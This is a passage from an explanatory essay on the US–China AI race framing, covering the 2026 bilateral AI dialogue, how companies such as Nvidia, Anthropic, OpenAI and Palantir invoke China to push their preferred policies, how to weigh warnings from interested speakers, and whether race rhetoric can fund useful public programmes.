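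The two governments did start to cooperate. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November the governments reported an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The same week, the new American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect.

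These events show that race talk doesn't make cooperation impossible. Trump was still promising American dominance when his government opened the channel, and he tightened the chip rules without abandoning the talks. Similarly, during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while both continued to build missiles.

The 2026 agreements are limited, though. An incident channel can help prevent a misunderstanding after something goes wrong, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. An understanding about military decisions depends on each government keeping its word unless someone can check. The agreements were also not entirely new, since Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

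Race talk may therefore have kept the two countries from reaching a more ambitious agreement, such as one to slow frontier development. Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to "globalist regulation" supports this suspicion, because he has linked it to the race with China. But the two governments would struggle to verify such an agreement even if they described their relationship in friendlier terms.

What governments do may also matter more than how they talk about AI. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American weapons sales to Taiwan. If it suspends the AI dialogue after another round of chip controls, the controls will be a more likely cause than the language of the White House plan. If the dialogue survives new controls but avoids every subject where either side thinks it is ahead, the race framing will be a better explanation.

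### Who gains from the framing?

The AI Now Institute reports that American technology companies and their allies have cited the race to argue against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. In an older paper, reproduced in the record of a House hearing, the institute countered that stronger competition among American companies would serve the national interest better than protecting the largest ones (AI Now Institute, 2025).

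Since then, AI Now argues, companies have gone beyond resisting regulation and now seek public investment, subsidies and other government support. Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the White House plan, with at least one in every policy proposal. But the companies don't all want the same policies:

| Who | What they wanted | How they linked it to China |
|---|---|---|
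| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could surpass America if it builds powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | America wins by selling its technology to the world |
| OpenAI | Freedom to train AI on copyrighted work | Chinese AI might otherwise prevail over American AI |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | The country that uses AI fastest in war will win |
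| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws | State laws would give China an opening to surge ahead |

Anthropic and Nvidia both describe AI development as a race but draw opposite conclusions about export controls, so a government cannot decide its chip policy from that framing alone. Each company's view of the race tends to match its business interests. Nvidia loses a large market when it cannot sell chips to China, while Anthropic's Chinese competitors are weaker without those chips.

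Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was warning about China. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. The fund opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain AI superiority.

Critics of the framing also have interests and connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded RAND and CSET, two of the organisations that appear to have influenced Biden's China policy. It would be unfair to dismiss Palantir's warnings because of its contracts while ignoring who funds the article that criticises them.

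#### Why an interested speaker may still be right

A financial interest makes a warning less informative. Suppose a company would warn that China was about to overtake America 90% of the time if this were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because the warning helps its business either way. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that to only 53% after hearing the warning. If a speaker with nothing to gain would give the same warning 90% of the time if the claim were true but only 20% of the time if it were false, the listener should raise it to 82%.

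Warnings about a race are best checked against evidence that does not depend on the speaker. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project failed this check, but other warnings have held up better. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Transformer describes as "stacked with industry insiders", said that China's progress in AI should concern all Americans. Some of the commission's members stood to profit from its advice, but the concern was reasonable, since Chinese laboratories now trail American ones by only about seven months.

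### What the framing can pay for

Defenders of the race framing can point to public investments that might not have happened without it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Members of Congress also cited competition with China in support of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry.

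Samm Sacks told Transformer that there is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The moratorium failed, so that is an overstatement, but if she is even partly right, people who want safer AI can use the same method. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for closer cooperation with the government on security, and Abiri quotes a proposal for federal agencies to develop "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". A Congress reluctant to regulate AI might fund such tests as national defence.

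Projects that depend on fear of China may lose their funding when the fear fades, and bad ones can be hard to cancel while it lasts. A useful test is whether a project would still be worth something if the threat turned out to be exaggerated. The education act easily passes this test because its students learned physics and Russian, which were useful whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead.
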